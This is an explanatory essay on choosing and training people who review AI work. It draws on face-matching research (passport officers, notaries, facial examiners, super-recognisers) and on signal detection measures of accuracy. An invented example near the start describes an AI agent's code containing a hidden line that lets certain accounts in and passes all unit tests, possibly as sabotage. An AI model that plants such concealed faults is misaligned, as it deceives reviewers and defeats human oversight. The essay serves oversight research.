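# Choosing and training people to check AI work: what face-matching research shows about catching subtle errors and sabotage

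## Why compare people who check AI work with people who match faces?

In human review of AI work, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. This person, the reviewer (or "overseer"), reads a report, a piece of code or a research result and then accepts, questions or rejects it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell their users to check the answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people who recommend oversight rarely ask whether anyone could do it well in a given system.

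The hard part of checking AI work is catching subtle flaws, meaning errors or deliberate faults that a quick reading does not reveal. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well reviewers do this. But psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people do a job that looks similar, deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. They have tested professionals as well as students, and they know a fair amount about how selection, training and experience affect accuracy. If the two jobs are alike enough, an organisation could use those findings to pick and train its reviewers.

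### Two flaws that a reviewer could easily pass

A report by the consultancy Deloitte on staffing at Wellington's city council, which came out in November 2025 and cost NZ$435,000, put the number of excess staff at 330. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reported that the consultants had double-counted, mixing current employees with vacant roles, and had used three-year-old employment data. The city's mayor says that AI wrote large chunks of the report, though it is unclear whether AI also produced the wrong figure. Either way, a reviewer couldn't tell that 330 was wrong just by looking at it, and would have to go back to the staff list and ask what the consultants had counted.

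The second case is invented but ordinary. An AI agent writes a function that decides whether a user may open a file. It also writes three unit tests, which are small programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The tests check that the owner gets in and that a stranger and a former employee do not, and all three pass. But one line among several hundred also lets in any account whose name begins with a certain prefix, and no test tries such a name. The line might be left over from debugging or it might be sabotage, and it would look the same either way. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its unit tests.

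### The people who match faces

Face matching is deciding whether two images, or a person and an image, show the same unfamiliar person. Psychologists call a pair that shows one person a match, and a pair that shows two different people a mismatch. Someone who travels on another person's passport presents the border officer with a mismatch. People match photographs of familiar faces almost perfectly and only struggle with strangers.

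Passport staff match faces as one part of an office job. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers in Sydney. At work, they compared applicants with their ID photos, compared photos for renewals and looked for fraudulent duplicate applications. They had done this for more than eight years on average. All but three had taken a short training module on comparing faces part by part.

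Facial reviewers make fairly quick comparisons for police forces and other agencies, often to produce leads for an investigation. (These reviewers don't check AI work.) Facial examiners are forensic specialists with long training who compare faces slowly, feature by feature, and may testify in court. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists the two as separate groups.

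Super-recognisers owe their skill to exceptional natural ability rather than training. Psychologists identify them with tests. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, screened 1,600 people to recruit 24 super-recognisers, requiring a score two standard deviations above the average on each of three tests. Some police forces now employ super-recognisers.

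Examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy in different ways. Towler and colleagues gave both groups a forensic proficiency test with 20 difficult comparisons. The examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on it and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours, yet their scores did not differ reliably. On another test, examiners did no better than students when they had two seconds per pair, but did better when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already accurate at two seconds. They also tended to answer "same person", and many of their errors were "same person" answers at or near the top of the confidence scale. The examiners never made errors of that kind. Anyone hiring people for a checking job would want to know about this difference in errors, which a single accuracy score doesn't show.

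### What the two jobs have in common

Both jobs require people to notice small differences. In *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022), 71 students judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person, then rated how similar each pair looked. The more alike two different people looked, the more often the students took them for one person (the correlation between similarity and accuracy on mismatches was −0.79). An impostor who can choose among passports will pick one whose photo resembles them. Something similar would hold for sabotage in code, since a saboteur has good reason to make a bad line look like the lines around it.

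In both jobs, most of the items checked also have nothing wrong with them. Nearly everyone at a passport counter is who they claim to be, and a reviewer who works with a good AI system will approve far more than they reject. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another from an AI agent gradually stop paying close attention.

Both jobs also offer little feedback. A passport officer who accepts an impostor will probably never hear about it. White and colleagues suggest that this is one reason officers don't learn from experience, and that some may not even realise the task is difficult. Reviewers of AI work often learn of their mistakes late or not at all. In Wellington the double-counting emerged only after the report was published. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that KPMG, another consultancy, withdrew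 a published report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue.

Finally, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in both jobs, although it is of some use for faces. Hahn and colleagues found only a moderate positive relationship between average confidence and accuracy among examiners and super-recognisers. Confidence seems to be least informative in the least accurate people. *Face matching and metacognition* (Kramer, 2023) describes earlier work in which the best face matchers were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the worst were about equally confident either way. In two experiments reported in *The effect of the proportion of mismatching trials and task orientation* (Stephens, Semmler and Sauer, 2017), confidence tracked accuracy well across all decisions taken together, but changing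 the share of mismatches badly distorted the relationship for "same" and "different" decisions taken separately. AI outputs add a further problem because the text itself can inspire confidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Where the comparison is weakest

These resemblances are a reason to expect similar limits in the two jobs, but only studies of people who check text, code and research can confirm or overturn that inference.

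The comparison's main weakness is that a reviewer can test AI work as well as look at it. Fysh and Bindemann call face matching an "image-bound" process, meaning that the observer can use only what is in the two photographs. A reviewer can run the file-access function with a strange account name, recount the staff list, or phone the health service and ask. Error rates from face matching may therefore be too pessimistic for a reviewer who has the time and means to run such tests.

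They could also be too optimistic. An officer at a counter knows exactly which two things to compare, but a reviewer first has to find the one wrong figure in a long report. Many AI outputs also have no single correct answer to check against, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and agents leave long, dense records that pile up quickly. Being able to run the code only helps if the reviewer does it, and a developer who approves a change after seeing three passed tests is in effect just looking.

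### How to measure a reviewer

Psychologists assess performance with measures from signal detection theory, because the percentage of correct decisions can be very misleading. These measures apply to any job in which people sort items into two kinds.

Imagine 100 items, of which 50 are flawed and 50 are sound. The share of flawed items is the prevalence, here 50%. Two reviewers check all of them:

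| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged (hits) | 42 | 25 |
| Flawed items accepted (misses) | 8 | 25 |
| Sound items flagged (false alarms) | 8 | 1 |
| Sound items accepted | 42 | 49 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2 | about 2 |
| Correct overall | 84% | 74% |

A miss is a flaw that the reviewer doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer does flag. The miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate, so A misses 16% of the flaws and B misses 50%.

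Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", describes how well a reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones, whatever their tendency to say "flawed". The idea is that every item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Sound items mostly give weak impressions and flawed items stronger ones, but the impressions vary, so the two bell curves overlap. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations:

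d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its midpoint, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the midpoint, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. Reviewer A's d′ is therefore 1 − (−1), or about 2. A person who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

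Reviewer B's sensitivity is also about 2, since z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2. B can tell good work from bad as well as A can, yet misses three times as many flaws because B has a stricter criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before saying "flawed". A's criterion is halfway between the two curves. B's is much further along, so B speaks up only when something looks very wrong. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer with low sensitivity needs more skill, better tools or more time, while a reviewer like B might only need to hear that false alarms do little harm.

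Real observers seem to differ in this way. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, the students who did better on matches tended to do slightly worse on mismatches, as one would expect if some said "same" more readily than others.

Prevalence also affects the percentage of correct decisions. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 items are flawed and that both reviewers keep their hit and false-alarm rates. A now catches about 8 of the 10 flaws and raises about 14 false alarms, so 84% of A's decisions are correct. B catches only 5 flaws but raises about 2 false alarms, so 93% of B's decisions are correct. By that score B looks like the better reviewer, but someone who approved every item without reading it would also beat A, with 90%.

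The same arithmetic helps to explain why the share of mismatches upset the confidence ratings in Stephens and colleagues' experiments. When half the items are flawed, A's verdict of "flawed" is right 84% of the time. When a tenth are, the same verdict from the same person is right only about 37% of the time, and nothing about the item in front of A has changed. (In practice people's rates shift too when flaws become rare, so the real picture is messier.)

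In some face-matching studies, people answer on a scale from strong support for "different people" to strong support for "same person". Researchers then usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen match gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen mismatch, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If the bell curves are equally wide, which d′ assumes, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 92%.

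### The Glasgow Face Matching Test

Much of the research relies on one standard test, which Burton, White and McNeill (2010) introduced in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*. They photographed volunteers from the front, in good light, with two cameras about 15 minutes apart. For the mismatched pairs, they matched each person with the most similar face in their collection. Test takers see two faces side by side and answer "same" or "different".

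The full version has 168 pairs, and 300 members of the public got 89.9% of them right on average. For the short version, Burton and colleagues kept the 40 hardest pairs, half of them mismatches, and gave them to 194 new volunteers. The average score was 81.3%, or seven to eight errors in 40. Individual scores ranged from 51%, barely above chance, to 100%. On average, the volunteers accepted 17.5% of the mismatches and rejected about 20% of the matches. Those two averages give a d′ of roughly 1.8.

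People who did well on the full face-matching test also tended to do well at picking out the one drawing among six that exactly matched a target (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation with memory for faces was weaker (0.29). So part of the skill appears to be careful visual comparison in general, though comparing drawings is very different from reading code.

*GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and Varela, 2022) presents a newer, harder version that varies the pose, expression and distance from the camera. It has two equally difficult forms, so researchers can test the same people twice, for example before and after training. When Kramer gave a 40-pair version to 220 people online, they averaged 75%, with a d′ of 1.57. Half the pairs in that version are also mismatches. The norms for both tests therefore come from people who saw mismatches in half the pairs, a higher rate than any passport officer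 sees.

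## How accurate are professional face matchers, and does experience help?

Most people who match faces at work are about as accurate as students who have never done the job, and long-serving staff do no better than recent recruits. The main exception is facial examiners, who make clearly fewer errors than the public, though nobody has established why.

### Three tests at the Sydney passport office

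White and colleagues tested the Sydney passport officers in three ways, and the first was the most like their real job. On a normal working day, 34 students posed as applicants and went from desk to desk. Each handed over a card with a code number. The officer typed it into a laptop, which showed a photo of either the student or someone else for ten seconds. The students didn't know which, so their behaviour couldn't give the answer away. Thirty officers each judged about 13 valid photos and 13 fraudulent ones. On average they rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

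The face matchers accepted one impostor in seven even though the test was easier than their job. The photos were only a few days old, whereas a passport photo may be several years old. The researchers also had to pick each impostor from a diverse group of 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor would look for a much closer likeness.

Two years later the researchers ran a test with pairs of photos, using 21 of the original students who had supplied a new picture and a scan of their current passport or driving licence. With no time limit, 27 officers and 38 university students compared the new pictures with either the two-year-old ones or the official ID. The two groups' overall accuracy did not differ reliably, though the officers did a little better in one of four conditions, when a new picture and an official one showed the same person. The officers also took much longer to decide.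 Both groups erred mostly by rejecting genuine pairs. Together they got 89.4% of the mismatches right but only 70.9% of the matches. White and colleagues point out that people look less like their old photos over time without looking more like somebody else.

On the third test, the short Glasgow test, 30 officers averaged 79.2%. The norm for the public is 81.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The officers saw each pair on a shared screen for only six seconds, so they might have done slightly better at their own pace.

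None of the three tests showed any benefit from experience. The staff ranged from recent recruits to people with more than twenty years in the job, but the correlations between length of service and accuracy were −0.24, almost exactly 0 and −0.11, none of which differs reliably from zero. Accuracy varied a great deal between individuals, but this variation was unrelated to how long they had worked there.

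A modest benefit could have gone undetected in a group this small. A correlation of zero among 27 officers is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.4, and ruling that out would take a much larger group.

### Notaries, bank staff and polling clerks

American notaries witness the signing of property deeds and other important documents, and they have to check the signers' identities. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, gave 848 notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students the same online test, with no time limit. Each of its 30 pairs consisted of a photo on a mock driving licence and a more recent photo, and half the pairs showed different people. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.70 for the notaries, 1.77 for the bank employees and 1.87 for the students, but these differences were too small to be reliable.

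Papesh also asked the professionals how many years they had been checking identities and how many they checked in a typical week. Neither number predicted accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the similar result from Sydney because the sample was so large. Papesh found that the data were about 12 times more likely if years of experience had no effect on sensitivity than if they did, and about 11 times more likely if the number of weekly checks had no effect.

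Older people scored slightly lower, and people with long experience tend to be older, so ageing could hide a benefit of practice. To check this, Papesh looked separately at professionals between 30 and 50. Those who never checked IDs did as well as those who checked a few each week and those who checked more than ten. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the busiest group had only 39 people, and ten IDs a week is far fewer than a passport officer checks.

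The most recent study concerns people with hardly any experience. The 2024 UK general election was the first in which voters had to show photo ID, and polling clerks, whom councils hire for the day, checked it. Burton, Dimmock and Salton (2026), in *Polling clerks' errors in face matching*, tested 57 of these clerks several months later, along with 50 students. The clerks scored 83.7% on the Glasgow test and the students 85.0%. On the more realistic Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs a studio portrait with a student card photo from several months earlier, the clerks scored 64.0% and the students 63.1%. Guessing on this test would give 50%.

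We can't tell from the clerks' results whether practice helps, but they do show that people given responsibility for checking faces aren't necessarily good at it. Parliament changed the law to prevent fraud, and according to Burton and colleagues, there was very little debate about whether the clerks could do what it required.

### Searching a list of lookalikes

Passport offices also try to catch people who apply for a second passport under a new name. Face recognition software compares the applicant's photo with a database and returns a short list of the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant's. Here a match is the sign of fraud, rather than a mismatch as at the counter.

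In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built lists of this kind from real Australian passport photos. The software searched more than a million images and returned eight candidates for each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one candidate with a photo from the applicant's previous passport, typically taken six to ten years earlier. They then tested 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work. Each officer judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

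The officers got 48.1% of the lists right, and a group of 48 untrained people got 47.6%. Choosing at random among the nine possible answers (one of the eight faces, or "not there") would give about 11%, so both groups did far better than chance. But an officer who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the real officers, without catching any fraud.

The time limit probably does not explain the low scores. In an earlier experiment, 36 students took as long as they wanted over similar lists and still averaged only 45% for adult applicants and 39% for children. White and colleagues suspect that the software makes the job harder, because a search through a million faces finds far better lookalikes than a researcher can find among a few dozen volunteers. Checking AI work might become harder in a similar way if automatic tests remove the obvious errors and leave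 people to find the ones that look most like sound work.

These staff made about 60 such checks a day on average, so they had plenty of practice. Again, years of service did not predict accuracy. In one respect the test was probably easier than the real job, because half of the lists contained the applicant. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

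### The specialists who do better

*Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviews 29 published tests, 12 of which found no significant difference between professionals and novices. But it concludes that two specialist groups, facial examiners and police super-recognisers, consistently beat novices.

Seven facial examiners took the candidate-list test and got 69.1% right, about 20 percentage points more than their colleagues. Because the group was very small and its scores varied so much, the average is uncertain by roughly 16 points in either direction. Larger studies also found an advantage for examiners.

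White, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*, tested 27 examiners at a meeting of an international working group on face identification. The examiners had 7.3 years of experience on average and came from many different workplaces, so the result isn't specific to one office. Their error rate on the Glasgow test was about 7%, compared with nearly 19% for the public. It was also about 7% on a set of pairs that the researchers had chosen because both software and good human matchers found them difficult.

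Towler and colleagues' proficiency test was closer to real forensic work, because the examiners had two months to complete it and could use their normal tools and procedures. The 16 examiners scored 91.0% (area under the curve), and the 106 novices scored 76.2%. More than half of the novices were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

Results are mixed for facial reviewers, who have less training than examiners and work faster. Phillips, Yates and colleagues found in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* that both reviewers and examiners beat students on a difficult test. But the passport staff who searched candidate lists, who had a similar title, did no better than the untrained group. Similar job titles seem to cover very different amounts of skill and preparation.

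The examiners' advantage came from picking the wrong face less often, whether or not the candidate list included the applicant. When the applicant was in the list, examiners were as likely as anyone else to answer "not there". White and colleagues suggest that examiners may be especially good at seeing differences between faces, which would help them catch impostors. *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers* (Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln, 2024) offers some support for this. In its experiments, examiners beat untrained people when someone had disguised themselves as another person, but not consistently when someone had merely tried not to look like themselves. The examiners also had no advantage on faces of a different race.

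### Why examiners might be better

Training is the obvious explanation for examiners' accuracy. Examiners get much more of it than other passport staff, and they work with other specialists who can discuss cases with them and correct their mistakes. Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, attribute examiners' accuracy to training and professional experience rather than to innate ability alone.

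In their own experiment, 27 specialists saw two complete faces and a third that was entirely covered, and had to say which of the two people the hidden face belonged to. They could uncover one feature at a time, such as the ears or the nose. They were often right after seeing only one or two features, and they chose different features depending on how the two visible faces differed, so they seem to know where to look. But they lost points for each feature after the first, which gave them a reason to stop early, and no novices did the task for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show that training produced this skill.

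Perhaps people who are good at comparing images are more likely to become examiners. The Australian Passport Office did not formally select its examiners when White and colleagues tested them, but the researchers note that some may have stayed in the role because they believed they were good at it. *Jack of all trades, master of one* presents evidence that fits both this explanation and learning on the job. It compared 85 forensic examiners who specialised in faces, fingerprints or firearms. Each group was best in its own field, as one would expect if its members had learned something there. But the examiners also beat novices outside their own fields. Some of what they had learned may have carried over, or forensic work may attract people who are good at noticing detail.

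Self-selection could also distort the evidence on experience. Suppose passport officers improve with practice, but the best ones leave to become examiners. The longest-serving officers who remain might then score no better than new recruits, even though each had improved. Every study described here compares different people at one moment, so none can rule this out. Researchers would need to test the same people when they start the job and again several years later.

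Examiners may also do better because they work slowly, but extra time apparently helps only people who know how to use it. The examiners' meeting included 14 people who did not compare faces at work, mostly managers, technical experts and administrators. They were as accurate as the examiners when given two seconds per pair, but the examiners did better when given 30 seconds. The passport officers in Sydney spent much longer than students on each pair of photos, but this barely improved their accuracy.

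(Towler and colleagues, who saw no advantage for examiners over students at two seconds, looked only at upright faces. The original analysis combined these with upside-down faces, and there the examiners did beat the students, though by less than at 30 seconds.)

Finally, examiners may just try harder. The managers and technical experts scored above the public norm on the Glasgow test despite having no practice, perhaps because the subject interested them. *Solving the Border Control Problem* uses this result to question whether students are a fair comparison group, since those who take part for course credit may stop paying attention when a task gets difficult. If so, examiners outscore students partly because the students make less effort.

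Effort can't fully explain performance, however. Passport officers presumably wanted to do well in front of their employer, but they performed about as well as students. *A grey area* describes a 1997 experiment in which Kemp, Towell and Pike offered experienced cashiers a financial incentive to spot false ID cards, and the cashiers still accepted about 35% of the false cards.

Nobody in the passport, notary or polling-clerk studies faced a penalty for a mistake, while a real notary who accepts an impostor may end up in court. Fear of punishment might well lead people to reject more impostors, but probably mainly by making them demand a closer match before accepting anyone, so they would turn away more genuine people too.

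### Why practice may teach nothing

People can learn from a decision only if they find out whether it was right, and passport officers rarely find out. They will also tend to get more feedback on rejections than on acceptances. Further checks may well show whether a rejection was right, but usually nothing more happens after an acceptance, even if the person was an impostor, so the officer can't tell a miss from a correct decision. If an officer checks 60 candidate lists a day and 1 in 400 involves fraud, the officer will meet a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, but will normally know about it only after catching it. An officer who catches no one for a year could reasonably conclude that none of the applications were fraudulent.

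Papesh recounts a case in which a notary failed to spot an impostor. In 2008 a group of con artists in Palm Springs murdered the art dealer Clifford Lambert. One of them then posed as Lambert in front of the notary, who accepted his ID and witnessed a document that gave an accomplice control of Lambert's bank account. The group took about $200,000. Later they went back to the notary and signed over Lambert's property and other assets. The notary had no reason from the first visit to look more carefully at the second. A fingerprint he had recorded in his journal eventually led to the group's conviction.

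Practice might even make people worse at spotting mismatches. The real owners of IDs often look quite unlike their photos, because they have aged, changed their hair or stood in different light. Papesh suggests that people who see this every day may become too tolerant of differences and overlook the ones that matter. The notaries in the experiment were slightly more inclined than the students to accept pairs as matches, but the difference was not reliable, so for now the idea is only plausible.

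White and colleagues suggest that officers may also overestimate how well they can match strangers, because people recognise friends and relatives easily. Officers who think the task is easy have little reason to change how they do it.

Reviewers of AI-written code probably get more feedback than passport officers, because ordinary bugs tend to surface once people use the software. Reviewers could get better at catching those bugs over the years. But a saboteur wants the fault to stay hidden, so a reviewer could approve several such faults without ever finding out. Years of experience would therefore not be evidence that a reviewer can catch sabotage.

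## How much is gained by choosing reviewers with a test?

If years on the job don't make people better at matching faces, an organisation could use tests to select people who are already good at it. People selected this way make fewer errors, but a realistic gain is about seven or eight percentage points of accuracy, and high scorers tend to lose a good part of their lead on a second test.

### How much people differ, and for how long

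In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) tested 114 students in Sydney, and their scores ranged from chance to perfect. Luck also spreads scores out, so selection is worthwhile only if the same people do well again on another day.

The students' main task imitated the passport-office job of checking the lookalikes that face recognition software returns. They did it twice, a week apart, with different faces each time, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.60. Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, in *A criterion-placement theory of face matching* (2026), report similar correlations, between 0.58 and 0.69 on both matches and mismatches, for 249 people who took two face-matching tests and repeated them a week later. Differences in face recognition are also partly heritable.

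So the differences are real and fairly stable, but with a correlation of 0.6, people's rankings can still change a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, only about four in ten of the people who scored in the top tenth on the first day would do so again a week later.

### How police forces find super-recognisers

Russell and colleagues introduced the term "super-recogniser" in 2009 for four people who came forward because they believed they had an extraordinary memory for faces. All four beat all 25 ordinary people on tests of face recognition. According to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, researchers sometimes count people as super-recognisers if they score more than two standard deviations above the average. About 2% of people would score that high on any one test.

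Researchers have never agreed on a rule for who counts as a "super-recogniser", though. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025), in *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures*, required a score about two standard deviations above average on at least two of three tests. Other researchers have used a single memory test. Ramon and Vowels (2026) point out in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* that one study accepted anyone who had scored above average on any test in the literature. Results for "super-recognisers" therefore come from groups of rather different ability.

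London's Metropolitan Police was the first force to recruit super-recognisers from its own ranks. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016) tested four of them in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* and found that they scored well above normal levels. But nobody had published how the force chose them, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from the selection tests.

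Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) filled that gap in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, which follows one selection from beginning to end. The New South Wales Police Force invited about 17,000 staff to take three tests on their work computers: the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a test of memory for faces, and a harder test that combines matching and memory. About 1,600 people finished all three. The researchers then applied two rules:

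- Under the weaker rule, a person's average across the three tests had to be more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm for the public. Fifty-four people qualified and 38 came to the laboratory for further testing.
- Under the strict rule, a person had to pass that mark on every test. Fifteen people qualified and 11 came. (These 11 were also among the 38.)

The follow-up took place many weeks later and used ten new tests. On those involving faces, the 38 officers beat university students by about 20 percentage points on average, and the 11 beat them by about 25. On the difficult candidate-list test, where seven facial examiners had averaged 69.1%, the 38 averaged 65.4% and the 11 averaged 73.4%. Gilbert (2023) reports in *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognizers in its ranks* that when the officers compared selfies with passport photos, their average error rate was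 20%, and even the best of them got 8% wrong.

The selected officers' 20-point advantage was measured against students, so it may overstate their advantage over the officers who would otherwise do the job. The wider group of police staff who took the screening tests matched the public norms on two of them but scored about 8 points above the norm on the Glasgow test. The selected officers may also have tried harder than the students, because they had volunteered and then won a place in a select group.

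Performance also varied widely within the chosen group. Two of the 38 did no better overall than the average student. Stantić and colleagues found similar variation among 32 super-recognisers. The group averaged 82% on a matching test that hadn't been used to select them, compared with 75% for people of the same age and sex, but three of the 32 scored at or below the comparison group's average.

### A test with real police images

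The New South Wales officers took tests designed by psychologists, which mostly used decent photographs of cooperative people. Ramon and Vowels asked whether such tests also identify people who do well with the images police handle.

In 2021 the researchers invited every officer in the Berlin Police, 17,767 people, to take three laboratory tests. One tested memory for faces. In another, officers matched photos of young people with photos of the same people about 25 years older. In the third, they sorted 40 photos into groups, one for each person they thought they could see. (There were only two people.)

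The officers then took beSure, a test made for the Berlin Police from real police material. It has 229 questions in five parts. Officers compare two faces in the easier questions and look for a face among many in the harder ones, sometimes in poor images or video. For the wrong answers, the designers chose faces that a face recognition algorithm had mistaken for the right person, so people who do well on the test avoid the software's mistakes.

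Only 270 officers completed everything, and 68 of them qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests. These 68 did better on average than the other 202 on every part of beSure. Ramon and Vowels report the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d. It was between 0.42 and 0.72 on the first four parts and 1.34 on the last and hardest. If scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.42 means the average super-recogniser beat about 66% of the other officers, and a d of 1.34 means they beat about 91%.

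This is a fairer comparison than one with students, since everyone was a police officer who had volunteered and stuck with eight tests. It's also good evidence that laboratory tests measure something that matters for real images. However, an organisation that relied on the laboratory tests alone would have turned away some officers who did exceptionally well on beSure. When Ramon and Vowels trained a program to predict from the beSure results who had qualified in the laboratory, it was right 65% of the time (averaged over the two groups), compared with 50% for guessing.

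The study has several limits. Only 1.5% of the invited officers finished, and a quarter of those were super-recognisers, so the finishers were clearly not typical. If the other finishers were also better than most officers, the gap between super-recognisers and ordinary officers would be larger than the study suggests. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Ramon helped to develop beSure and advises the Berlin Police. Although beSure uses authentic material, it is still a test, and the study did not measure how the officers performed in their casework.

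### Ability or criterion?

People who are good at seeing that two photos show the same person usually aren't especially good at seeing that two photos show different people. Baker and colleagues analysed results from 548 people on three face-matching tests, and the correlation between accuracy on matches and accuracy on mismatches ranged from −0.05 to −0.42. Many psychologists have taken such results to mean that the two decisions depend on separate mental processes.

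Baker and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, called the criterion-placement theory. Some people say "same" unless the differences are obvious, while others say it only when the faces look very alike. In a group with many people of each kind, those who do best on matching pairs will tend to do worst on mismatched pairs, even if nobody has more ability with one kind of pair than the other.

To test this, the researchers statistically controlled for each person's criterion, averaged over two tests. The correlations between match and mismatch accuracy then became positive, between 0.28 and 0.61. People who readily said "same" on one test also tended to do so on another (correlations of 0.55 and 0.59).

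The positive correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers calculated the criterion from the same answers. With the criterion held fixed, only sensitivity can vary, and higher sensitivity improves accuracy on both matches and mismatches, so some positive correlation was bound to appear. In a stricter check, Baker and colleagues took each person's criterion from the session a week later. The correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.12, and the second was not reliably different from zero. The researchers think these figures are too low, because the two sessions used different pairs of faces, adding noise that would hide part of the relationship.

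They also simulated people whose ability and bias varied independently. The correlation between match and mismatch accuracy was −0.67 when bias varied more than ability, and about zero when the two varied equally. So the theory can produce the pattern psychologists keep finding, but two separate abilities could too. Baker and colleagues accept that the correlation alone can't show how many processes are involved.

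For anyone who designs a selection test, the practical consequence is the same under either explanation. The test must count misses and false alarms separately. Suppose two candidates each check 50 flawed and 50 sound items:

| | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items accepted (misses) | 5 | 20 |
| Sound items flagged (false alarms) | 20 | 5 |
| Correct overall | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |

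The overall scores are identical, but D misses four times as many flaws, so an organisation worried about sabotage would prefer C. Scoring only the flaws caught would be no better, because it would make C look far more able than D, and someone who flagged every item would get a perfect score.

A change of criterion can look like greater skill if only the matches are counted. In *Solving the Border Control Problem*, one group of 20 people earned an extra £1 for every 10 percentage points by which they beat chance, and another group earned no bonus. On the Glasgow test, the paid group wrongly rejected 4% of the matches, compared with 9% for the unpaid group, but they also wrongly accepted 15% of the mismatches, compared with 12%. Their sensitivity was not reliably higher, so the bonus mainly made them say "same" more often. Seven super-recognisers got about 97% of both matches and mismatches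 right, which a change of criterion can't achieve. But only three of the seven were reliably more sensitive than the comparison groups when the researchers analysed them individually.

### How narrow is the talent?

Reviewers of AI work meet many kinds of flaw, so it matters whether people who are good at one kind of checking are also good at others. Dunn and colleagues gave the 38 New South Wales officers tests that relied less and less on faces. When only the face was visible, the officers beat students by 23 percentage points. When the face was hidden and the body was visible, their lead fell to 13 points. In a test with photos of houses, the officers scored 81% and the students 68%.

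The officers were no better than the students at remembering which background a face had appeared against (64% and 63%). This suggests that they weren't simply trying harder, since extra effort should have helped on that test too. They seem to have a general talent for comparing images, which is strongest for faces.

The talent can fail to help even when the images are faces. A morph is a digital blend of two people's photos. If a passport office accepts one, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) showed 80 people sets of ten passport-style photos, half of them morphs, and asked them to pick out the digitally manipulated images without telling them what the manipulation was. The participants found slightly under half of the morphs and wrongly picked about a quarter of the genuine photos.

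All 80 also took a difficult face-matching test, but their scores did not predict how well they had detected the morphs. The correlations were 0.07 and −0.03 in the two groups of 40. This makes some sense, since a morph is a single image with nothing to compare it with. A person could be excellent at telling faces apart and never look for signs of morphing, such as a ghostly outline of someone else's hair.

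Once participants knew what to look for, people in one group who had been good at spotting mismatches tended to be better at spotting morphs (a correlation of 0.40). In the other group, which had also practised with feedback, the correlation was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Robertson and colleagues had found a similar link in an earlier experiment, but they describe it as modest and in need of larger studies. Natural ability may help only after people know what kind of flaw they are looking for.

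Super-recognisers do have an advantage in spotting faces that AI has generated from scratch. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues asked people to tell such faces from photos of real people. The 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15%, but they outperformed a group of motivated people who were above average at the task by only 7% (d = 0.55). So the choice of comparison group can halve the apparent benefit of selection. A d of 0.55 means that nearly three in ten of the motivated group did better than the average super-recogniser.

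The researchers traced part of the super-recognisers' advantage to how average a face looks. AI-generated faces tend to be unusually average, with proportions close to the middle of the human range. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face artificial the more average it was, and the comparison group showed no such pattern. But super-recognisers still often mistake AI-generated faces for real ones, and a cue like this might disappear if the makers of image generators changed their methods.

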